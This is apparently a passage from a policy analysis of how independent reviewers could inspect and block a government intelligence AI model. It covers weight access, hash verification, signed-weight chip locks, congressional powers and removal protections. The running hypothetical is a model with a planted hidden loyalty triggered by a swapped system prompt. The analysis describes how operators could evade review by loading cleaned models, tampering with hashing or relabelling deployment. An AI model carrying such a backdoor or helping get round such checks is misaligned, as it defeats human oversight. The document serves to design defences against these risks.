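Popular software for studying a model's internals gives its users the complete weights, so RAND warns that it breaks these rules as normally run. The AI program's staff could check each piece of the reviewer's code for hidden copying, but this would be slow and would show them what the reviewer was looking for. If the code ran in a sealed room, they wouldn't need to check it, because it couldn't get the weights out of the building whatever it did with them.

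Reviewers need some way to export their results. RAND suggests, among other things, allowing each approved researcher one gigabyte of output a month. A thief wouldn't need the full two terabytes, because models still work fairly well when each weight is compressed to four bits, which would reduce this one to 500 gigabytes. A single dishonest reviewer would need 500 months, or nearly 42 years, to take that much. If all ten reviewers conspired for the whole 30 days, they could take ten gigabytes, or 2% of the compressed model.

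RAND advises a wide margin because the valuable part may be ten times smaller than the file. If so, the ten conspirators would have a fifth of that part after a month and all of it after five months. The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly over output limits, which some thought incredibly useful and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. The limits should do little harm to a review, since the text of a 300-page report takes up about a megabyte.

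A cap on data doesn't protect secrets that fit in a sentence. Such insights can leak through conversations or a visible screen, according to a later RAND report that extends the same framework to the ideas behind a model. A reviewer's notebook might contain the technique that put the program a year ahead of its rivals, so someone has to read the notes before they leave the room. If the program's own security staff do it, the director will learn the same day which officials' names the reviewer has been testing.

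Monitoring the computers creates the same problem. RAND recommends recording every sensitive use of the weights and having people check samples of what goes in and out. That is sound advice for preventing theft, but a program under suspicion would have a motive to spy on its reviewers. The CIA once searched a computer network set aside for Senate staff who were investigating it. A workable arrangement would let the program record who enters the room and how much data leaves it, and have a security officer who answers to the reviewer read the content.

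The program normally decides which facts about itself are secret, so it could black out the most important finding in the reviewer's report. The reviewer should therefore be able to send the unredacted report to readers who already hold the necessary clearances, such as the intelligence committees of Congress. The program would then have a short period, perhaps ten days, to mark secrets for removal from any public version.

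Better security can also shut reviewers out, either by accident or because someone uses it as an excuse. For developers facing foreign intelligence services, RAND recommends hardware that accepts only simple requests to use or train the model. It also recommends confidential computing, which its experts overwhelmingly agreed was important. In this setup, the chip keeps the weights encrypted and runs only code that the developer has approved in advance, and that code may release only the model's answers. A reviewer would then have only black-box access unless the program had also approved the reviewer's tools.

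### Matching the inspected weights to the model in service

A clean report is useful only if the program runs the model the reviewers inspected. A cryptographic hash identifies the inspected file. Software reads the whole file and computes a short string from it, 64 characters long under the common SHA-256 standard. Changing one weight in a trillion gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. At a gigabyte per second, hashing two terabytes takes about 33 minutes.

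The reviewer would hash the weights in its own room when the inspection begins. On the day the model enters service, it would hash the weights on the machines that serve the agencies and compare the two hashes. It would repeat the check later without warning, in case someone swapped the file after the first visit.

This works only if the reviewer computes both hashes, because a program that reports its own hash could send the correct one while running other weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regularly checking the model in service against a reference hash, ideally through a channel that the hardware enforces. They also recommend independent verification before deployment that the model matches an authorized version. In the invented case, the director could not be allowed to choose the verifier.

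The hashes may differ for an innocent reason. The program may reduce the weights to four bits each so that the model needs fewer chips, and the smaller file will have a different hash. The reviewer can deal with this by reducing the inspected file with the same software and hashing the result. Programs also tend to split a large model into many files, so the reviewer would keep a list of hashes.

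The same weights can behave differently under different instructions. Developers usually give a model a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that users don't see. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker could swap the system prompt for one that contains the trigger for a hidden behavior. The director's model could pass inspection under neutral instructions and later receive new ones containing the phrase that activates its loyalty. The hash of the weights would not change, so the reviewer should also hash the system prompt, the filters and the other software around the model. No hash can cover the documents that users submit, because they change with every request.

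Fine-tuning changes the weights, so each new version needs its own review, and under a plan like the Pentagon's the program might retrain the model often. If the program produced a new version every week and each needed a 30-day review, the reviewer would never catch up. The reviewer could give minor updates a shorter review, in which the program hands over the added training data and the reviewer repeats its main tests on the old and new versions. But a small amount of data can plant a hidden behavior, so a short training run does not guarantee that an update is minor. The reviewer should decide which updates are minor, and the agencies can keep using the last version that passed while they wait.

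### The program's premises or a separate copy

A reviewer with its own copy of the weights in its own building would have the most freedom. It could work at any hour with nobody watching, and the program could not secretly replace the model during the review.

The objection to giving reviewers access to the weights is that someone could steal them. RAND notes that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy, however well the developer guards the main one. It recommends that developers keep copies in a small number of central locations, allow no more than 20 people to make them, and require several people, including a senior executive, to approve each one. It also lists outside auditors among those whose credentials could give an attacker a way into the network. At the security level meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal insiders, it would bar all third-party services from accessing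 the weights. A director could cite that rule to refuse any outside reviewer, unless a law had already made the reviewer an authorized user.

RAND accepts more than one copy of the weights if each has the same protection. A separate site for reviewers would need its own guards, shielding and isolated network, and someone would have to carry the model's two terabytes of weights there.

If reviewers work on the program's premises, the weights don't have to be moved to a second building. But if they use the program's own computers, they would have to trust the people they are investigating. Program staff could load a cleaned version of the model for the visit and tamper with the software that computes the hash, so that the hashes appear to match.

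A compromise seems better than either. The reviewer would bring its own computers into a locked room inside the program's secure building, and the program would copy the weights onto them while both sides watched. The program would guard the building, and the reviewer would hold the key to the room. The computers would stay there after the review. This still creates another copy of the weights, but the building's existing guards and walls would protect it.

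The number of people with access is harder to settle. Ten reviewers would use a fifth of the 50 places that RAND allows for a sealed room, and three teams of ten would use 30. Some experts RAND consulted insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, which might leave room for one small team. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. A government that wants several review teams could make each one smaller and have them take turns in one room.

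The program's own copy of the weights isn't perfectly safe either. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet reach its highest security level, which is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. The fair question is how much one more guarded copy and ten more cleared people would add to that existing risk, and nobody has measured this.

### How the executive can shut a reviewer out

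All these arrangements assume that the reviewers keep their clearances. The law gives them little help if the executive decides otherwise.

In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' cases, could not examine the Navy's reasons for denying a worker a security clearance. Thomas Egan was a laborer at a naval facility in Washington State that refits Trident submarines. The Navy denied him a clearance because of his past drinking problems and his criminal record, which included convictions he had left off his job application. It then dismissed him because the job required a clearance. By statute, the Navy could remove him only for cause, and he could appeal to the board.

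The U.S. Supreme Court wrote that nobody has a "right" to a clearance and that an agency may refuse one for reasons unrelated to a person's conduct, such as close relatives in a hostile country. It also held that outside bodies without the relevant expertise cannot judge an agency's prediction about whether someone might compromise secrets.

In the invented case, the director's superiors could therefore withdraw the lead reviewer's clearance on day 12. She would keep her title and salary but could no longer enter the room. If her post required a clearance, they could then dismiss her for not having one, as the Navy did with Egan. Egan was legally protected against removal without cause, but the Navy used his lack of a clearance as the cause.

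A reviewer who lost her clearance would probably get no help from the courts, even if she could show a bad motive. In *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland* (2024), an FBI employee lost his clearance after failing three polygraph tests, and then lost his job. He claimed that the real reasons were his race, his national origin and his protected speech. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) barred it from reviewing those claims, including the constitutional ones. Presidents have also used the power to revoke clearances against critics. In 2018 President Trump announced that he had revoked the clearance of John Brennan, a former CIA director who had criticized him.

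Congress may have more room to act than these cases suggest. In *Egan*, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that courts are reluctant to intrude on the executive in such matters "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Fisher (2009) argues in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a paper for the Law Library of Congress, that officials read too much into the decision. The case began as a dispute over what Congress had intended in a statute, and Fisher thinks the Court strayed from that issue when it discussed the President's constitutional powers.

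In *Egan*, the Court traced the President's control over secrets mainly to his role as commander in chief, and said it exists "quite apart from any explicit congressional grant." A President could cite this against a law that ordered him to give a particular person access. *Egan* didn't settle that dispute, because no such law was before the Court.

A more cautious law would still let the President withdraw a clearance but would remove the incentive to do so. Congress could require written reasons and a prompt replacement, and pause the review period until the replacement arrives. Withdrawing a clearance would then only delay the director's own model. This works only if the reviewer has some power over the deployment date, since otherwise the model could be deployed while the review was paused.

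### Access rights for inspectors general and for the Dutch committee

American law already has a strong access clause. The Inspector General Act of 1978 created internal watchdogs in federal agencies and entitles them to all records and other materials available to the agency that relate to the agency's work. Since 2016, agencies have been able to cite another law to refuse access only if that law expressly mentions inspectors general and limits their access.

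The clause is weaker in matters of national security. The Secretary of Defense may stop the department's inspector general from conducting an audit or investigation that needs information about intelligence or sensitive operational plans, if the Secretary decides that national security requires it. The inspector general then has 30 days to notify Congress, and the Secretary has another 30 to explain the decision. If the Secretary refused on the first day of the invented case, the notice could reach Congress on the day the model entered service and the explanation a month later. The CIA's director has a similar power over that agency's inspector general under a separate law, but must send his reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days.

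The Act, too, was written with documents in mind. A program's lawyers might argue that a file of weights is not a record, and even if they lost, a right to the file would not give reviewers the 25 chips needed to run it.

The Netherlands has gone further by giving its reviewers direct access to the intelligence services' systems. Its Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) checks whether the civilian service AIVD and the military service MIVD obey the law. According to CTIVD's *Tasks and responsibilities*, it has direct access to all the relevant information and systems of both services. Their staff must answer its questions, and it can question them under oath at hearings. DutchNews (2025) also describes its access to the AIVD's computers as independent. The committee chooses what to investigate, according to its annual report for 2022 (CTIVD, 2023).

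This is closer to what a model reviewer needs than a right to request documents, since people can only request documents they know exist. According to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven't gotten their processes in order* (2026), a 2026 CTIVD investigation found that too many people in the services could see too much data, and that the services kept it for too long and used it for purposes the law doesn't allow. The committee made thirteen recommendations. Bits of Freedom, which campaigns for digital rights, also interprets the report as suggesting that the services are training their own AI on the data. An overseer limited to documents it knew to ask for could easily have missed such a project.

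When CTIVD found a problem, it could recommend changes to ministers but had no binding powers, according to Bits of Freedom's *Also scientists call for binding supervision of secret services* (2022). A separate commission, the TIB, makes binding decisions in advance on whether the services may use methods such as wiretaps, according to AIVD's *Regulatory commission*.

Dutch safeguards also depend on who is in government. DutchNews (2026) reported that the defense minister has proposed letting the services collect data without prior permission on anyone they consider a threat. On its website, CTIVD joined the TIB in calling the bill unbalanced and warned that it would erode safeguards. A later Congress could similarly weaken an American access clause.

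### An access clause for the national model

Broad wording invites disputes. In 2018 the Energy Department used an internal order to narrow what the board overseeing safety at its nuclear weapons sites could see, although the law creating the board had not changed. A clause for the national model would need to be specific on at least these points:

1. **Materials.** The reviewer may examine the weights, every saved version, the training data and code, the training logs, the system prompts and the filters. The clause names each of them, so that nobody can argue about whether weights are records.
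2. **People.** The law reserves a fixed number of places on the access list, for example twelve. The reviewer fills them with staff who already hold clearances, vetted by an agency outside the department that runs the program.
3. **Lost clearances.** An official who suspends a reviewer's clearance sends written reasons to the intelligence committees within seven days and clears a replacement of the reviewer's choosing. The review period stops running until the replacement starts work.
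4. **Room and computers.** The program provides a locked room in its secure building. The reviewer brings its own computers, with enough memory to run two versions of the model at once, and has a guaranteed share of the program's chips for full retraining.
5. **Tools.** The reviewer may run any software inside the room. If the program adopts hardware or encryption that accepts only approved code, it approves the reviewer's tools before the system goes into use.
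6. **Privacy.** The program may record who enters and how much data leaves. It may not read the reviewer's questions, results or notes.
7. **Fingerprints.** The reviewer computes the hashes itself, in its own room and on the machines in service, and may repeat the check without notice.
8. **Changes.** The program reports any new weights, system prompt or filter before using it. The reviewer decides whether the change needs a full review or a short one.
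9. **Testimony.** Program staff and contractors answer the reviewer's questions, under oath if asked, and do not need their superiors' permission.
10. **Reports.** The complete report goes straight to the intelligence committees. The program has ten days to mark secrets for removal from a public version and may not change the findings.
11. **Refusals.** Only the head of the department may refuse access, in a signed statement that reaches the same committees within seven days. The review period stops running until access resumes.

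## Powers to block deployment

Access to the weights doesn't by itself let a reviewer block deployment. Suppose the reviewer in the invented case finds the model's loyalty on day 20. The director disputes the finding, and the President orders the intelligence agencies to start using the model on day 30 as planned. What happens next depends on which power Congress gave the reviewer.

| Power | Who has to act | If nobody acts | Easiest way around it |
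|---|---|---|---|
| Private report | The program's superiors, to stop the model | The model enters service | Ignore the report |
| Recommendation that needs an answer | The head of the department, to accept or reject it | The model enters service | Reject it, or answer late |
| Report-and-wait rule | Congress, to pass a law against deployment | The model enters service when the period ends | Deploy early, or veto the law |
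| Spending certificate | The reviewer, to release the money | Nobody may pay to run the model | Pay from another budget |
| License | The reviewer, to permit the model's use | Running the model is illegal | Decline to prosecute |
| Technical lock | The reviewer, to sign the weights | The chips won't load the model | Use chips without the lock |

The third column matters most, because a President who wants the model deployed can usually ensure that no one acts. If no one acts, the model can enter service under a report, a recommendation or a waiting period, but not under a certificate, a license or a lock.

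### Reports and recommendations

A private report goes to the program's superiors, and perhaps to the intelligence committees. In May 2026 the White House was considering a similar government review of companies' models, which would not necessarily block a release. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, objected that review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. In the hypothetical case, the President's order would not break any law, though the report could still persuade the people allowed to read it.

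Requiring an agency to answer a review body's recommendations adds a written record. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites, sends recommendations that the Secretary of Energy must accept or reject. If the Secretary accepts one but later finds it impracticable for budget reasons or because it would interfere with the required weapons stockpile, the U.S. Code requires a report to the President and to committees of Congress. In 2019 the board had to press the department for a formal answer about safety defects at a Texas weapons plant, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB Demands DOE Formally Accept or Reject Pantex Safety Recommendations* (2019). The same month, the department rejected another recommendation, on protecting workers from fires and explosions at its tritium facilities in South Carolina, according to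 Leone (2019), *DOE Dismisses DNFSB Recommendation on Savannah River Tritium Safety*.

This timetable would be too slow for the national model. The U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023) requires the board to submit a draft at least 30 days before the final version. Under the same rules, a reviewer who found the loyalty on day 20 could not send a final recommendation until day 50, when the model would have been in service for almost three weeks. The law has a faster procedure for imminent or severe threats, but according to PolicyRisk's *Title 42, §2286d*, it leaves the final decision to the President, who has already made his decision in this case.

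### Waiting periods and votes in Congress

Congress can't give its intelligence committees a binding vote on deployment, because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Immigration law allowed the Attorney General to suspend a deportation but let either house of Congress overrule him. Provisions of this kind were common, and Congress put at least 163 into 89 laws between 1970 and 1975. When the Attorney General suspended Jagdish Chadha's deportation, the House of Representatives voted to overrule him. The Court held that the vote was legislation because it changed the legal rights of people outside Congress, and that legislation has to pass both houses and go to the President for signature or veto. A vote by a single committee to block the national model would fail for the same reason.

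The decision left room for a report-and-wait rule, which bars an action until a fixed time after Congress receives a report on it. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1934 law that kept new rules of court procedure from taking effect until the Attorney General had reported them to Congress and the session had ended. In 1973 Congress used such a waiting period to delay proposed rules of evidence, which it later revised.

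If a 60-day wait started when the reviewer reported on day 20, deployment would be illegal until day 80. Congress could use that time to pass a law against deployment. But the President would presumably veto the law, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. If the override failed, he could lawfully deploy a model with a known loyalty on day 80.

The President could also refuse to wait out a required notice period. In 2014 the Obama administration sent five Taliban prisoners from Guantánamo Bay to Qatar in exchange for an American soldier, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. It argued that the notice would have interfered with the President's duty to protect American lives. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded after the transfer that the Pentagon had broken the law and spent money it had no authority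 to spend.

An expiring authorization would give Congress more control. In *Chadha*, the U.S. Supreme Court listed time limits on authorizations among the lawful means Congress has to control agencies. If the law permitted use of the national model for only one year at a time, both houses would have to vote to continue it, and either could end it by not voting. This is nearly the same power as the veto the Court struck down, but it is legal because permission ends unless Congress renews it. The drawback is that a useful model could be shut down because Congress neglected the renewal or was quarreling over something else. Congress let a law on access to business records lapse in March 2020, and the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) notes that the older rules returned except for certain investigations already under way. A program's lawyers would ask for a similar exception for models already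 in use.

### Certificates and licenses

A spending certificate is the reviewer's signed statement that a particular version of the model has passed review. Without it, officials may not spend money to run that version. The Constitution allows money to leave the Treasury only under a law, so a presidential order can't replace a missing certificate. An official who certifies an illegal payment may have to repay it personally, which gives officials far below the President a reason to refuse.

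A model costs much less to run than to train, so an agency could buy the 11 to 25 chips that a single copy needs out of another budget. The law should therefore cover all federal money, not just the program's own. Even then, the certificate would probably stop a launch across all the agencies, which takes contracts and staff, but it might not stop the use of one copy to draft the President's daily assessments.

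A license requirement makes it illegal to run the model without permission, regardless of who funds it. As with a nuclear power plant's license, the reviewer could attach conditions and later suspend the license if the model's summaries began to favor the director. In the hypothetical case, everyone who obeyed the President's order would be breaking the law. But the Justice Department answers to the President, and he can pardon anyone who broke the law for him. The threat of prosecution would mainly deter contractors and officials who expect to keep working after he leaves office and don't trust him to pardon them.

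Congress can't give its own staff powers to block deployment. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) concerned a law to eliminate the budget deficit, which required the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to work out spending cuts and the President to order them. Congress could remove the Comptroller General by joint resolution for reasons such as inefficiency or neglect of duty. The Court held that he was carrying out the law, because he used his own judgment and his figures bound the President. It also held that Congress may not keep the power to remove an officer who carries out the law.

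A certificate would bind the program in much the same way. The audit office or a committee's experts could examine the model and report on it, but the officer who signs the certificate would have to be someone Congress can't remove, though the President may be able to.

Both cases also show how to draft a law that still works if a court strikes down part of it. The rest of the immigration law stood after *Chadha* because it contained a clause keeping the valid parts in force. The deficit law had a backup procedure in case a court struck down the main one. A law on the national model could impose a 60-day waiting period if a court voids the certificate.

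### A lock on the chips

A technical lock works even if officials disobey the law. The reviewer holds a secret number, called a private key, and the program's chips hold a matching public key. To approve a model, the reviewer uses the private key to digitally sign a hash of its weights. Before loading the weights, each chip recomputes the hash and uses the public key to check it against the signature. The chip won't load the weights if anyone has changed them or if the reviewer never signed them. Phones use the same method to reject software that the manufacturer hasn't approved.

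The reviewer could divide the private key among five members so that any three can sign. No single member could then approve the model under pressure, and losing one member wouldn't stop approvals.

On day 30, the locked machines would be unable to carry out the President's order. To run the model anyway, his staff would need unlocked chips, or engineers willing to replace the public key with their own. The program has copies of the weights because it trained them, and a dozen unlocked chips could run one copy. A lock fitted after training is therefore close to useless. The reviewer would have to control the keys on all the program's chips before training began, and inspect the machines for changes.

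An owner with physical possession and enough time can defeat even a well-made lock on deployment, but the lock causes delay and requires more people to knowingly take part in something illegal. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered code locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with allies in Europe. Those locks keep other people from using the weapons without the President's approval, and there seems to be no precedent for a lock that restrains the President.

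### The President's claims as commander in chief

A President who defied the reviewer would probably argue that the Constitution makes him commander in chief and that Congress can't choose his tools for war and intelligence. He might have raised this objection years earlier, when signing the law that gave the reviewer its power. President Reagan signed the deficit law in 1985 but said that the Comptroller General's role made it constitutionally defective, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Bowsher*.

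The best-known test of such claims came in 1952, when President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within eight weeks. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a President's power is at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress, and that he can then win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress can't limit.

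Congress has good arguments that the power to deploy the national model doesn't belong to the President alone. The Constitution lets Congress fund the armed forces and make rules for them, and Congress created the CIA by statute. A law that keeps an unreviewed model out of service looks more like a rule about equipment than an order about how to fight. The President could cite the Supreme Court's statements in *Egan* about his authority over classified information. No court has decided a similar case, and a law that interfered with a particular military operation would be harder to defend.

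A lawsuit would also need an injured plaintiff, which *Clapper* lacked. Chadha qualified because he faced deportation. In *Bowsher*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on a union member who would lose a scheduled benefit increase, and it didn't decide whether the members of Congress who had sued were entitled to do so. Congress could authorize the national model's reviewer to sue, but judges might decline to resolve a dispute between two parts of the executive branch.

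Secrecy can keep a violation out of court. After the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some Americans' international communications without the court orders that a 1978 law required. His lawyers relied partly on his powers as commander in chief. Telephone companies cooperated, and the public learned of the program only in December 2005, from The New York Times. Congress later protected the companies from lawsuits, and a contractor asked to run an unlicensed national model would know that.

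### Courts and commissions that approve secret surveillance

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which President Bush bypassed, created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, a panel of federal judges that meets in secret and decides whether the government may wiretap suspected spies and terrorists. In Britain, judicial commissioners, who are serving or retired senior judges, must approve many surveillance warrants after a minister has signed them. In the Netherlands, the TIB reviews ministers' approvals in the same way. Two of its members have long experience as judges, and the third is a technical expert. Officials may not start the surveillance until these bodies approve it, except in emergencies.

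| Body and year | Requests | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| American surveillance court, 2025 | 257 | 3 in full, 15 in part | 1.2% in full |
| British commissioners, 2024, interception and hacking only | 6,095 | 9 | 0.15% |
| Dutch TIB, 2025 | 4,615 | 206 at first, 60 in the end | 4.5%, then 1.3% |

The low denial rates can make the court look like a rubber stamp because they leave out what happens before a decision. American officials have to show the court a draft at least seven days ahead, and they change or withdraw what the judges won't sign. Counting only final applications, the court approved surveillance in all 250 that asked for electronic monitoring in 2025. Counting the drafts, the U.S. Department of Justice reports that judges granted 157 of 257 as proposed, modified 82, and denied 18 in full or in part, so almost four in ten were not granted as written. The Administrative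 Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that the law has required publication of these counts since 2015.

IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), from the office that supports the British commissioners, counts 13 refusals across all powers and 93 cases in which the commissioners asked for more information before deciding. They eventually approved most of the 93, sometimes after the applicant revised the request. IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributes the low number of refusals to careful applications and rigorous commissioners. Lenient commissioners would produce the same figures, so the figures alone don't show how rigorous the review is.

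The Dutch figures are more informative because they include what happened to requests after a refusal. The services got almost 70% of the rejected requests approved after revising them, often by targeting fewer people. The TIB would not accept the rest, about one request a week, in any form. Carelessness, such as missing information, caused more than a quarter of the civilian service's rejections.

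The reviewer of a national model would face more pressure than any of these bodies do. A judge who refuses one wiretap among hundreds does little harm to the government, whereas refusing the national model could idle an enormous investment. Stopping something already in use is even harder. In one Dutch case, the TIB expected to rule against extending an operation that had run for years. It suggested that the service apply under a different law and approved that request at once, so the operation continued. That may have been sensible, but the case is a reason to require approval before a model's first use.

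Lawmakers can also weaken a binding approval power. The Dutch services had complained that the 2017 intelligence law obstructed them, as the TIB (2025) recalled in a letter to parliament. In July 2024, a temporary law replaced prior approval for some methods with binding CTIVD powers during and after their use. A model reviewer would need both kinds of power, since some of a model's loyalties will show only after months of real work.

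A government can hinder a reviewer by limiting its budget or withholding documents, and Britain offers examples of both. The Home Secretary, whose own warrants the commissioners check, set the 2025/26 budget of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) at £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary refused to show the head commissioner certain documents, which he obtained only in September 2024. A government has less reason to do either if the model needs a license and can't run until the reviewer has finished, because cutting the reviewer's staff or withholding files then delays the model too. The same tactics help the program if the model can run once a waiting period ends, whether or not the review is finished.

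### Emergencies

In a war, people might die while officials wait for a reviewer. The surveillance bodies let officials start first and seek approval afterwards in urgent cases. In the United States, the Attorney General can authorize emergency surveillance but has to apply to the court within seven days. A British commissioner has to decide on an urgent warrant within three working days. In 2024, about 9% of interception warrants and 19% of warrants for hacking into devices were urgent, according to IPCO.

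Dutch ministers can approve urgent requests orally, but if the TIB later finds the approval unlawful, the service must destroy everything it collected. Officials used this procedure for 2.9% of requests in 2025, down from 5.7% in 2023. Ordinary review was fast enough for most purposes, since the TIB handled about 96% of requests within a week.

Destroying the results works for intercepted phone calls. It works badly for a model, because the President can't unread a slanted assessment, and a loyalty that the model has passed to its successor stays there after someone switches the model off. An emergency override for the national model should therefore be narrower than the ones for wiretaps:

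- The President signs it personally and names the emergency and the task.
- The intelligence committees receive it, with the reviewer's findings, within 48 hours.
- It ends after 14 days, and only a new law can extend it.
- The model may not write code or help train another model while it lasts.
- The reviewer receives a full record of what the model does.

Automatic expiry is the most important of these. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to skip the waiting period for about $8.1 billion in arms sales to Saudi Arabia and other countries. Congress passed resolutions against the sales, but he vetoed them and the Senate failed to override him. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses end a declared emergency without the President's approval, but Congress changed the law after *Chadha*, and the President can now veto a resolution to end one.

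In the hypothetical case, an override signed on day 30 would reach the committees by day 32 and expire on day 44, so the President could use a disloyal model for two weeks, for one stated purpose. The President would seldom need an override, because the agencies could keep using the last version that passed. If the model has a technical lock, opening it in an emergency should require a second official, because a block that the President could lift alone would be only advisory.

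### Reviewers and policy

An unelected reviewer with a veto might use it to make policy. For example, it could decide that the agencies shouldn't rank threats by computer at all, and call that a safety finding. Congress can reduce this risk by limiting the grounds for refusal to the model's integrity and safety: whether it has a secret loyalty or another planted behavior, whether its operators can control it, whether it reveals secrets to people without the right clearance, and whether the weights to be deployed are the ones the reviewer inspected. Elected officials would still decide whether the agencies should use AI for a given task.

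The Dutch commission has the wider job of deciding whether an operation is necessary and whether the intrusion is proportionate to the aim. More than half of its 206 rejections in 2025 rested at least partly on proportionality, which requires judging how much loss of privacy a threat justifies. A model reviewer can mostly avoid such questions, though there will always be cases where the meaning of "safety" is unclear. Officials and reviewers could disagree in good faith about whether a model that recommends military force too readily is unsafe or merely hawkish.

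Written reasons and a right of appeal would help with the hard cases. Since July 2024, Dutch ministers have been able to appeal some decisions of the review commission, the TIB, to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court. The defense minister appealed once in 2025 and won, because the commission had misunderstood how widely he meant to use his approval. Someone should be able to correct such mistakes. But because its decisions can be appealed, the TIB, which had 17 staff at the end of 2025, now writes much longer decisions and takes longer over some cases. For the national model, the block should stay in force during the appeal, and the judges would need clearances and their own technical advisers.

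### What counts as deployment

Any of these laws would take effect at "deployment", so the program would have an incentive to call its use of the model something else. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 gives a President 60 days to end "hostilities" that Congress hasn't approved, or 90 in some circumstances. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that American air strikes in Libya didn't amount to hostilities, and the operation continued past the deadline.

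The obvious way around a block on deployment is to call the deployment a test. On day 30 the President could announce a 90-day operational test involving every intelligence agency. Analysts would read the model's summaries and send its assessments to the White House, just as they would after a launch. Limiting the number of users wouldn't solve this problem, because one copy used by the President's staff could do more harm than a thousand used by clerks.

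A better definition of deployment depends on what people do with the output. It could cover any use of the model, or of a model derived from it, except the automatic steps of its own training and tests registered in advance with the reviewer. A registered test would have an end date and use copies of documents, and its results would go only to the testers, who may not act on them. The President's operational test would not meet the last condition.

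Training needs an exception because it often has a model produce answers that software then scores, and the reviewer can't approve each of millions of such steps. But the exception has to be narrow. If it covered anything that helps with training, the engineers in the invented case could keep having the model write code for its successor. Under the definition above, they would have needed approval before they began, which was before day 1.

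Requiring a license for internal use would probably burden the program more than any other part of the law, because a model that speeds up research is most useful to its own developers, who want it as soon as it works. A month's review of each new version would slow them badly. The reviewer could instead issue a limited license for internal use after a week of basic tests, on condition that a person approves every change the model makes to training code and that the reviewer receives the logs.

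## Protection from removal by the executive

A reviewer's power to refuse a license offers little protection if the President can replace the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer in the invented case finds the model's loyalty on day 20 and refuses a license. If the President dismisses her on day 21 and her replacement signs, the model enters service on day 30 with a valid license. Congress used to guard against this by allowing the President to dismiss certain officials only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that such limits are unconstitutional for the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. The ruling probably covers any reviewer who can refuse a license.

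### From a postmaster to the Federal Trade Commission

The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to the President and requires him to ensure that the laws are faithfully executed. Impeachment is the only procedure it describes for removing officials. When Congress created the first departments in 1789, James Madison argued that the power to dismiss officials was part of the executive power. Congress worded the laws to fit that view, though lawyers still dispute how much it meant to settle.

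In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Court adopted Madison's view. President Wilson had dismissed the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 law required. The Court struck down the requirement, reasoning that a President can't be responsible for officials he can't remove.

Nine years later the Court made a large exception. President Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), two years into a seven-year term. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and Roosevelt gave no such cause. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Court ruled unanimously for Humphrey's estate. It reasoned that the FTC assisted Congress and the courts and exercised no executive power. Congress later created many more commissions with the same protection.

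In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld protection against dismissal without cause for a prosecutor appointed to investigate senior officials. She was an inferior officer, meaning an official with a superior below the President. The Court also remarked that the FTC's powers would by then count as executive, at least in part, which left the 1935 ruling without its original justification. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Court struck down the same protection for the single director of a consumer finance agency. It left exceptions only for some inferior officers and for expert commissions without substantial executive power.

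President Trump tested what remained of this protection in January 2025 by dismissing Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB). A judge reinstated her, but in *Trump v. Wilcox* the Supreme Court suspended the reinstatement in May while the case continued. The Court thought that the board probably exercised considerable executive power, and that wrongly keeping a dismissed official in office would do more harm than wrongly keeping her out. A dismissed reviewer would therefore probably be out of office during the lawsuit, even if she eventually won.

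### What the Court decided in 2026

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democrat from the FTC on the ground that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court upheld Slaughter's dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that officials who exercise the President's power must be removable by him at will. In his account, *Humphrey's Executor* survived only in its observation that an agency with no executive power need not follow this rule. He added that if anything more was left of the decision, the Court overruled it.

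The opinion sets some bodies aside:

- The Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, may keep its protection because it follows the tradition of the early national banks. The Court confirmed this the same day by five votes to four, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) reports.
- The Court left open the position of judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges.
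- Bodies that only investigate and inform, as an aid to Congress in making laws, may hold no executive power at all.

The opinion doesn't explicitly address inferior officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), but its broad language puts their protection from removal in doubt.

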